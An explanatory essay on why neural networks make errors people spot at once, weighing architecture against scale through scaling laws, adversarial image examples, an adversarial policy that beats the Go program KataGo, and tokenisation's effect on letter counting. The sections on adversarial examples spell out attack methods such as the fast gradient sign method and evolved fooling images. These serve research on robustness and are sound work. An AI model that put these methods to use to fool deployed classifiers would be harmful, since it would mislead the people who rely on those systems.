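# Why neural networks make mistakes people spot at once: limits of architecture or lack of scale

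## Obvious failures, architecture and scale

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers using examples. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. The best of them reach gold-medal standard in programming contests and contribute to research mathematics, but they still have obvious failures, which are errors that a person without special knowledge readily recognises.

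Researchers disagree about whether obvious failures come from a network's architecture or from a lack of scale. The architecture is the design fixed before training, which determines how the network encodes its input and which operations it applies, in what order. Scale is the number of parameters and the amount of training data and computation. If a lack of scale is the cause, developers can eliminate these failures by scaling up the same design, rather than having to build a different one.

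Two examples come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google DeepMind published in November 2026. In one task, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. The answer is four. In another, the picture shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Each step is trivial (find a word, count to its third letter, note the colour), yet models from several companies get both tasks wrong.

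Kelly and colleagues admitted a task to the exam only if it met three criteria, which together make a fair definition of "obvious". Simplicity means that anyone can easily explain the task and the error. Relatability means that a person can solve the task by common sense or by looking, without expertise. Shock value means that the error seems absurd given what else people believe the model can do, so it depends on people's expectations as much as on the network. None of the criteria refers to how a network computes, so the obviousness of an error does not by itself indicate its cause.

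The selection also required that at least one of five models fail each original task at least once in four attempts. Error rates on the exam will therefore overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

### How a network computes and how it learns

A network works on lists of numbers, and it does so in layers. A layer takes a list x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, and passes each result through a simple function f, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

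output = f(Wx + b)

Each layer's output is the next layer's input. Without the function f, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. The entries of W and b are the parameters, and large language models have many billions of them.

Training starts from random parameters. The procedure runs the network on examples and measures its error with a formula, the loss. For every parameter it then calculates how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This collection of slopes is the gradient, and the procedure moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

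new parameter = old parameter − (step size × slope)

Gradient descent repeats this step many times. Each step follows only the slope at the current setting of the parameters, so training is not guaranteed to end at the best setting. Much of the later argument therefore depends on the distinction between expressivity, which is the range of functions an architecture can compute for some setting of its parameters, and learnability, which is about which of those functions training finds in practice.

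Most current language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. Models that accept images convert small patches of the image in a similar way. The transformer's layers then apply attention, in which each position in the sequence takes a weighted average of information from other positions.

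The weights of that average depend on the content. From the numbers at each position, the layer computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it gives a score to every position j that i may draw on, by multiplying the query of i and the key of j entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The new information at i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In "the mug is cold because nobody refilled it", the position of "it" might put a weight of 0.8 on "mug" and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other words. Training shapes the tables that produce queries, keys and values, so the network has to learn where attention goes.

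A forward pass is one run of the input through all of a network's layers. In a language model, it produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, often by a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because of the random draw, the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

The number of layers is fixed, so a single forward pass goes through the same number of successive steps for a hard question as for an easy one. Chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can then read back, loosens this restriction. For the neon sign, a model can write out each word letter by letter with its colours and then pick the third, instead of having to produce "green" straight away. Every extra token requires another forward pass, but this computation happens while the model is answering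 and does not count as scale.

### What more scale buys

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Post-training then adjusts the model with selected examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as answering a mathematics problem correctly.

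The pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average prediction error over all tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

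This average falls with scale in a strikingly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training computation, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Later work added a constant, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) sets out:

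L(X) = ε + (X₀/X)^α

Here X is the quantity that grows, X₀ and α are constants fitted to measurements, and ε is the error that remains however large X gets, because natural text is never fully predictable. If α is 0.1, ten times as much X removes about a fifth of the error above ε, and halving that error takes roughly a thousand times as much X.

A related formula treats parameters N and data D separately:

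L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes E in the scaling law as the loss of an ideal model, the middle term as the penalty for having only N parameters, and the last term as the penalty for training on a finite sample. Why the loss should follow a power law remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

A model's average loss can keep falling while a particular error persists. The simplest reason is that rare tokens barely affect the average. Suppose one token in a million depends on counting objects correctly, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.1, which is close to mastery. Its average loss would fall by only 0.0000029. For comparison, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed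 sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. The improvement from learning to count would be too small to notice even against the slower rate.

Language models also do not get better at predicting all tokens at once. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters through their training. At a given average error, largely the same tokens were improving most in models of every size, while others did not improve.

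Abilities can also appear abruptly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes how performance on a task typically stays at the trivial level as training computation grows, then rises sharply at a point that nobody knows how to predict. Part of the abruptness comes from scoring. On a multiple-choice question, a model's probability for the correct option can rise from 0.1 to 0.3 without changing the score, which changes only when that option becomes the most probable. A compatible explanation, in *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), traces the jumps to the difficulty of learning which tokens attention should focus on.

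Abilities can also grow while the loss hardly changes. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later. It attributes the progress between them almost entirely to post-training and to models that reason at length before answering. A change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison somewhat. For models whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that scores on a broad index of abilities at a fixed pretraining loss rose about half as fast as the best scores overall.

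The scaling laws give reason to expect that larger models will generally make fewer mistakes, but we can't use them to predict at what scale a model will count the mugs correctly, or whether it ever will. Kaplan's group also found that a network's depth and width have minimal effects on the loss within a wide range. If some task does need more successive steps than a shallow network has, the average loss is unlikely to show it.

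### An early form of the question

People suspected that odd errors point to something deeper before large language models existed. In 2015 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered two behaviours of image classifiers: they would confidently assign meaningless patterns to a familiar category, and they would misclassify a picture after a minuscule change. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* shows an example of each, a pattern that one network labelled a cheetah with 99.6 percent confidence and a picture of a dog that was labelled an ostrich after slight changes to its pixels.

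Goertzel (2015), in *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today's Deep Learning Algorithms?*, hypothesised that both behaviours reflect limitations in the internal representations these architectures learn, meaning the patterns of numbers their layers use to encode a scene. He suggested that networks could avoid both behaviours if their internal states corresponded to an "image grammar", which breaks a picture into parts and relations much as a school grammar breaks a sentence into subject and verb. *Symbol Grounding via Chaining of Morphisms* (2017) gives an example rule for written characters: a vertical stroke sometimes stands next to a circle, as in "b" or "d".

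Representing an image as objects made of parts might help a network avoid these mistakes. Such a network would not classify a spotted pattern without a head or legs as a cheetah, and a faint change to the pixels in a picture of a dog would leave the dog's parts where they were. If the network represented each mug as a separate object, with or without steam, it would need to do little more to count them.

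The hypothesis does not settle whether a network lacks such representations because its architecture cannot form them or because training did not require them. The 2017 paper reports that a separate program had mined grammar-like relations from the states of a deep network called DeSTIN. This suggests that a network can contain such regularities without a built-in grammar, but it does not show that the network uses them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) extends Goertzel's concern to large models, arguing that disorganised internal representations may limit their ability to generalise. Its main experiment points to training as the source of the disorganisation, because networks trained by gradient descent to draw a picture were far more disorganised inside than networks that drew the same picture but came from an open-ended evolutionary search.

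### Four possible causes

"Architecture or scale" is thus too coarse a choice. At least four different things could make a model miscount the mugs.

*The architecture cannot express the solution.* No setting of the parameters gives the right answer on every input of the relevant kind. This can happen despite a 1989 theorem guaranteeing that a network with a single hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function. The width needed may grow with the problem, but a transformer applies the same finite set of layers to ten words or ten thousand. The encoding can also destroy information. If the steam disappears when the system shrinks the picture, no later layer can recover it.

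*Training does not find the solution.* Some setting of the weights would count correctly, but gradient descent never reaches it. This can happen when half of a method works no better than none of it, so the gradient does not lead towards the whole method. It can also happen when a shortcut lowers the error early in training. For example, if most training pictures with mugs show one or two, answering "two" already does fairly well.

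*The objective or the data reward something else.* In these cases training succeeds, but at a different task from the one people have in mind. Pretraining rewards probable text, and few captions on the internet give the number of mugs that are not steaming, so the model's training hardly covers accurate counting.

*The model has the ability but uses it unreliably.* It counts the mugs correctly on most runs and miscounts them on others. Pass@k measures how often a model succeeds in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k measures how often it succeeds in all k. A model that is right nine times in ten, independently each time, has a pass@4 of 99.99 percent and a pass^4 of 66 percent. Kelly and colleagues built their exam around this gap, which even the best models show.

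These causes can combine, and unreliability in particular needs further explanation, since something must have made the ability fragile. The causes also differ in how much scale helps. An architectural limit is a failure that no amount of scale removes while the architecture stays the same, whereas a deficit of scale is a failure that shrinks towards zero as the same architecture is scaled up. A bad objective doesn't fit easily into either category, because the error may persist in a larger network and look like an architectural limit even though different training data would have fixed it.

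### Four tests

A mathematical proof can establish that no transformer of a certain kind computes a certain function, whatever its parameters. Experiments can't establish this, because they only cover networks that somebody trained. But the proof depends on assumptions about the precision of the numbers, the number of layers, and whether the model may write a chain of thought. Relaxing any of these assumptions may mean the theorem no longer applies. Other proofs construct parameters that do solve the task. They show that the architecture can express a solution, but not whether training would find it.

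To see how error changes with scale, researchers train the same architecture in the same way at several sizes and plot the error on the task itself instead of the average loss. They can fit the same formula with a floor, ε, to this curve. If the best fit has ε at zero, the failure looks like a lack of scale. A floor above zero means that some of the error doesn't shrink with scale, but wrong labels in the data would produce a floor just as an architectural limit would. Extrapolating the curve is risky because the error can drop suddenly after a flat stretch or level off beyond the last measurement. Commercial models are poorly suited to this comparison because their developers change the data, the post-training and sometimes the design between versions.

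One test is to train the same architecture differently, by changing the examples, their order or the objective. If the failure disappears, the architecture can both express the solution and learn it, and one clear success is enough to show this. If the failure persists, that is much weaker evidence of an architectural limit, because some other training method might have worked. The retrained model needs to be tested on new tasks of the same kind, since a model trained on thousands of pictures of mugs may count mugs correctly and still miscount candles.

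One way to test whether architecture causes a failure is to train two designs with the same parameter count, data and computation, then compare their errors. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* compares the average loss of transformers with that of designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It fits a power law to each design and compares the coefficients, which is more informative than comparing two single models because one design may start with a higher loss but improve faster. To study an obvious failure, one would measure error on the task instead of loss. If the other design avoids the failure, then architecture matters, though it may matter only by making the solution easier to find. Showing that the original design could not have represented the solution at all would still require a proof.

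## Images and board positions built to fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network err where a person would not. These errors are artificial, but they are useful for studying the roles of architecture and scale because researchers have spent more than a decade trying to eliminate them with larger networks, different training and different designs.

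### Two discoveries

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They kept the parameters set by training fixed and adjusted the pixels until the label flipped. This worked for every picture and network they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals.

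The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. One classifier still identified 51 percent of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them barely legible, but adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Changes computed for one network also often worked on another. Changes computed for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer made a network with 100 units misclassify 20 percent of the digits, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors.

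The same paper gives some early evidence about scale. Doubling each hidden layer from 100 to 200 units only raised the average change needed to fool the network from 0.058 to 0.065, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack also worked on a network with about a billion parameters, which was very large for the time.

A year later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced meaningless images that networks classified with high confidence. Their program mutated images at random and kept a mutation whenever it raised the network's confidence in some category. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images that look nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99 percent confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories classified the program's patterns of regular shapes with a median confidence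 of 88 percent.

Some of these fooling images shared features with the objects the network labeled them as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many of the images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as evidence that networks learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects, since a network that had learned what a fox looks like should be less confident when an image contains many pairs of fox ears.

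Researchers also retrained the networks with the fooling images in a category of their own. For digits, fifteen rounds of this gave no protection, because the evolutionary algorithm kept finding new images that worked. For photographs, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 pictures that people had bred with similar software, many of them recognisable, into the fooling category, because it had learned, at least in part, to recognise the style of the image generator.

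### Many small changes add up

The first influential explanation was surprisingly simple. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a classifier with no hidden layers, which gives a class a score by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e. The score rises most if the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by e and lowers every input that has a negative weight by e. Every term then pushes the same way:

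largest shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so n is 150,528. Goodfellow and colleagues used e = 0.007 in their best-known example, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the shift is 0.007 × 150,528 × 0.01, or about 10.5. If the other scores don't change, softmax turns this into a 36,000-fold increase in the odds of that class. Random noise has much less effect than an aligned change because its signs are random, so the terms mostly cancel and the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

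Real networks have a nonlinear function between layers. But designers choose functions that are nearly linear, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero, because they make training easier. If a network is nearly linear around a picture, the recipe carries over with the slope of the loss in place of the weights:

change to each pixel = e × (sign of the slope of the loss for that pixel)

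The fast gradient sign method alters an image in a single step, changing each pixel by at most e. At e = 0.25, people can still read handwritten digits, but one network misclassified 89.4 percent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The linear explanation also covers fooling images, since a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit classifier, it gave some digit a probability above one half 98 percent of the time.

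They compared this with a radial basis function network, which gives a high score only to inputs near particular points. It still misclassified 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2 percent, and it never mistook noise for a digit. It also generalised poorly. They tried deeper networks of this general kind, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted even its training data badly under gradient descent. So architecture can matter here, but nobody knew how to train the resistant designs well.

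On this account, more scale should not help much. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so larger pictures should be easier to attack, and adding more parts that are nearly linear does not stop the small changes from adding up. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that resists the attack, but that ordinary training does not require the network to learn one. They did not call the weakness an architectural limit.

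Later results have cast doubt on this explanation. A network built from the replace-negatives-with-zero function is made of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where the joins fall on a line from an original picture to its altered version. The two pictures lay on different pieces, and there were more joins in the adversarial direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the picture. This seems to me too strict a test of the general idea, because many aligned changes can add up without the sum being exactly linear. However, without exact linearity, the arithmetic above only illustrates the mechanism and doesn't derive it.

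### Fragile features

The linear account also says little about why a network has the weights it has. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call any number f(x) computed from the picture a feature, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

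average of y × f(x) > 0

A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture. A fragile feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from fragile ones, because both lower the loss.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture imperceptibly so that a network would assign it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures just look mislabelled, such as dogs marked as cats. The researchers trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

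If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have been right about 10 percent of the time. It was right 63.3 percent of the time when the new classes were picked at random, compared with 95.3 percent after training on the original collection. In a harder version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so that everything a person can see pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent, which the network can only have achieved by using patterns in the alterations.

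"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes the reverse experiment, in which the pictures were rebuilt to contain mainly features that an already robust network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to attack. This is evidence against blaming the architecture, because only the data had changed.

Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct attacks without them, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the resulting examples adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular set of parameters. Fragile features may also be less alien than they first seemed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. In *Investigating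 Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the alterations computed for several networks revealed a frog-like shape in what had looked like noise.

If this account is right, more data of the same kind will not remove the vulnerability, because fragile features predict the labels in the new data too. In the terms of the previous section, the cause is the objective and the data, and a larger network would be better optimized for the same objective.

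### Features that share neurons

More recent work looks at how a network stores its features. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 features if each is to have a direction entirely of its own. Networks seem to store many more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the layer's reading of feature j is

reading = aⱼ + sum over the other features of aᵢ × (overlap of vᵢ and vⱼ)

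The second part, interference, normally stays small because few features are active at once. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 40 other features. If two of them are fully active in an ordinary picture, they add 0.2 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who raises all 40 by 0.25 adds 1.0, as much as a real cat would.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of very small networks more than tripled as their features came to share directions, but it drew no firm conclusion about networks in practical use. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues controlled this sharing by passing a small network's information through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When they kept the layer's width fixed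 and added classes, robustness fell steadily.

Stevinson and colleagues repeated this with transformers trained on CIFAR-10, where they could check whether attacks followed the pattern that the overlaps predict. The correlation between predicted and actual patterns was 0.89 with two dimensions for ten classes, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The narrowest networks classified only 59 percent of images correctly, although a different architecture that lost less accuracy showed the same trend in interference. They conclude that interference is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible cause, and the low correlation in the wider network suggests that another cause matters more there. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the evidence from deeper networks is correlational.

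Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the boldest claim, that the primary cause may be features sharing dimensions. When they trained toy networks to resist attacks, the networks packed in fewer features per dimension. In real image classifiers, they could measure sharing only indirectly, by how well a second network could split a layer's activity into separate features. The second network did this better for classifiers trained to resist attacks, as one would expect if their features shared less.

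The effect of scale depends on whether dimensions or features grow faster. A wider network has more room for features, but with more data it also learns more of them. A network may also not use all of its width. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common training setting that keeps parameters small, a layer with 384 dimensions came to use only about six of them, and attacks again closely followed the overlaps between features. Gorton and Lewis add that sharing dimensions among features lets a network act like a much larger one. If they are right, making a network robust reduces its capacity, so a robust network has to be larger than a fragile one to do the same job.

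### Training against attacks

All three accounts allow for a remedy that changes the training but not the architecture. Adversarial training uses the network's current parameters to alter each training picture so that it fools the network, then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered picture correctly. This trains the network to minimise the worst loss within the permitted range of changes, not just the loss on the original picture.

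Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digit images altered to fool it, which cut its error on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86 and 90 percent, so the gain came from the attacks and not from extra variety in the training images. The network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81 percent.

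Their attack took one step, and later tests are much harsher. The standard test for CIFAR-10 runs four strong attacks, each allowed to change every pixel value by up to 8/255. A network with ordinary training that classifies 95 percent of clean pictures correctly gets none right under this test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much scale could improve adversarial training. They trained networks of one architecture, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures. They then fitted the same scaling law that describes language models, which has separate terms for parameters and data.

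The researchers let the formula's floor and data term depend on how realistic the generated pictures were. Using the formula as a guide, they trained a network that classified 73.71 percent of pictures correctly under attack, about three points above the previous comparable record. Another group had gained 0.4 points by redesigning the same architecture.

Extrapolated further, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack would climb slowly and level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the paper's best network used.

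A ceiling like this could look like an architectural limit, so the team examined the errors behind it. Three members classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had got wrong. Many no longer matched their labels, because they had become ambiguous or now looked like a different animal to both people and the network. The team judged 727 of them invalid. If people would have got every other picture right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

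The ceiling therefore probably reflects bad test items more than any property of networks. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scores 79 percent and people an estimated 96 percent, which is still a large gap. The human estimate is shaky because it rests on three insiders and on the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures, and because the attacks targeted the network and not the people. By the definitions used here, the remaining error seems to come from a lack of scale, but it shrinks far too slowly for scale alone to be a practical fix.

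### Results since 2025

Bartoldson's group scaled up training that was designed to resist attacks. Scaling up ordinary training appears to do less. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They collected samples by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network's confidence passed 90 percent, then estimated along how many independent directions the samples spread out. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along each direction, their main measure is

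dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

which gives 10 if the samples vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the rest.

Real CIFAR-10 pictures of a given class form a set with about 10 dimensions. For an ordinary network, the set of confident inputs has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, so it fills nearly the whole space of images. This would explain both discoveries of 2013 and 2014, because almost any noise and almost any picture of a dog would lie close to something that the network confidently labels "cat".

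The result also held for CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions from a very large dataset. The set of images it matched to a caption covered more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the figure was no lower for a caption of random letters. Even with far more data and a different objective, the set was still much larger than the set of images a person would match to a caption.

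Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller sets, but even the most robust had sets of about 250 dimensions. In a few classes where the more robust networks had their smallest sets, samples that started as noise turned into recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Salvatore and colleagues regard the excess dimensions as the origin of adversarial examples. Their comparison of existing networks can't establish this, because adversarial training might shrink the sets and improve robustness independently.

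Ordinary scaling has mixed results even on milder disturbances. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists failure rates on pictures with common corruptions such as blur and noise, which are not optimised to fool a network. For two CLIP models of nearly the same design, going from 400 million to 2 billion training pictures lowered the average rate only from 38.4 to 37.5 percent. A larger CLIP model trained on 1 billion pictures from a different collection had a rate of 21.7 percent, so model size or the choice of pictures seems to have mattered more than the number of pictures.

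### People are slightly susceptible too

Alterations designed to fool a network can also influence people, so the contrast between the two is less sharp than the definition of an adversarial example suggests. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018) flashed altered pictures for a fraction of a second and found that the alterations made people err more often, in the direction the attack intended. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023) removed the time limit, showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People picked the one altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when neither picture showed a cat.

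These effects are small. A network switches its answer with near certainty, while people given time still see the original object and only lean toward one answer when forced to choose. But that leaning fits the view that the alterations contain traces of real features. Bartoldson's group also observed that attacks on robust networks tend to produce pictures that mislead people even when they have time to look, which fits the same view. As a network becomes more robust, fooling it seems to require changing what the picture shows.

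### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go offers a way to test whether these failures are peculiar to images, where an attacker can adjust thousands of numbers by invisible amounts. Every move in Go is legal, visible and discrete. The strongest Go programs also do more than run a network once. In KataGo, a leading open-source program, a network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses it to examine many possible continuations before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

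In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs beat it easily. Its main strategy is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups while the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, then loses dozens of stones at once. A human player of moderate strength would see the danger many moves earlier.

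Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and beat KataGo and other top programs without help from a computer. Giving KataGo more computation per move reduced the problem, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo searched millions of positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo against it. For the third, they trained a new program built around a vision transformer, whose attention can connect any two points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, and a plausible theory was that such a network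 fails to track a ring because it never processes the whole ring at once.

The retrained versions of KataGo defended much better against the original attack. But newly trained attackers still beat all the defences, winning roughly nine games in ten against the developers' version and roughly eight in ten against each of the others. Most of the new attacks were again variations on the ring.

The transformer's failure is the most informative result for this question because it shows that convolution was not the essential cause of the weakness. The programs still shared self-play, in which large rings under attack seldom arise because neither side has learned to aim for them. This suggests that training is the cause, but architecture may also be responsible, since both designs have a fixed number of layers and following a long chain of stones around a board may take many successive steps. The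 retraining results are also ambiguous. They show that a program can learn to answer the rings it has seen, but not whether any amount of such training would teach it to recognize surrounded rings in general.

### Was Goertzel right?

In *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today’s Deep Learning Algorithms?*, Goertzel blamed both kinds of image error on the internal representations that these architectures learn. Later evidence supports him on the representations. The experiments on interference create and remove vulnerability by changing only how a layer stores its features. The repeated fox ears are what one would expect from a network that detects parts without checking how they fit together, a check that an image grammar would supply.

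The evidence is weaker for Goertzel's suggestion that new architectures could fix the problem. The same kind of network that gets nothing right under attack after ordinary training gets more than 70 percent right after adversarial training, and Ilyas and colleagues gained robustness by changing only the training images. In Go, the same attack also worked against a very different architecture. Goertzel also expected these limitations to hinder the use of such networks inside larger AI systems. KataGo is such a system, combining a network with a search procedure. It is superhuman in ordinary play but still inherits the network's weakness.

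None of these experiments tested a network with an image grammar built in, so his specific proposal remains open. Go shows why it is still attractive. A few lines of conventional code can find every stone in a ring and count the empty points next to it without error, because they treat the ring as one object. Two quite different networks apparently still had no reliable way to do this after millions of games.

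## Letters and digits hidden by tokens

Unlike the Go networks, which received the position of every stone, a language model that has to count the r's in "strawberry" receives tokens instead of letters, because a program called a tokeniser converts the text first. Developers choose the tokeniser before they train the network, so it is part of the architecture by the definition used here.

### How text becomes tokens

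Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes as a way of compressing text. The method starts with a vocabulary of single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a large body of text, and adds the most frequent pair as a new token. It then replaces that pair with the new token throughout the text and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

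Suppose the text contains "berry" five times, "merry" three times, "her" twice and "dry" once. The first four merges are:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | "berry" becomes | "merry" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 10 | b er r y | m er r y |
| 2 | r + y | 9 | b er ry | m er ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 8 | b erry | m erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 5 | berry | m erry |

The tokeniser splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "ferry" becomes "f" and "erry". Real vocabularies usually have 30,000 to 300,000 tokens.

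Every token has an identification number, which the network uses to look up a list of numbers called the token's embedding. Training sets the embeddings along with the other parameters. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the typical split of "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry". If their identification numbers are, say, 410, 7215 and 19008, the network receives only those three numbers, and nothing about 19008 indicates that "berry" has two r's. To count the r's in the word, the network must have learned that "st" contains none, "raw" one and "berry" two, and it must then add them up.

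A token always has the same spelling, so its letters can still be recovered, unlike a detail such as steam that is lost when a system shrinks a picture. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with five letters each contains half a million letters, which is little for a network with billions of parameters to store. The spellings are hard to find in the training data. As Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) note in *The Strawberry Problem*, people almost never write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them.

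### Knowing the letters and using them

Models learn spelling but often fail to use it. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested models with 7 billion to 132 billion parameters on the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, with four solved examples before each question. Most letter tasks had a whole-word counterpart to check that the model understood the instruction.

The models spelled out words very well but did much worse when asked whether a word contains a given letter, even though spelling out the word would have answered the question. When asked to insert something after every occurrence of a given letter or word, Command-R+, one of the larger models, scored 72.8 points lower with letters than with words.

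Edman and colleagues also replaced the words with random strings of consonants, which tokenisers split into pieces averaging 1.6 characters instead of 5.4. The models did as well or better on these strings in every task but one, even though meaningless strings ought to be harder for a language model. This is good evidence that the tokens themselves cause some of the errors. The exception was joining separate letters into a string, where the models sometimes turned "c q n r w" into "conquer".

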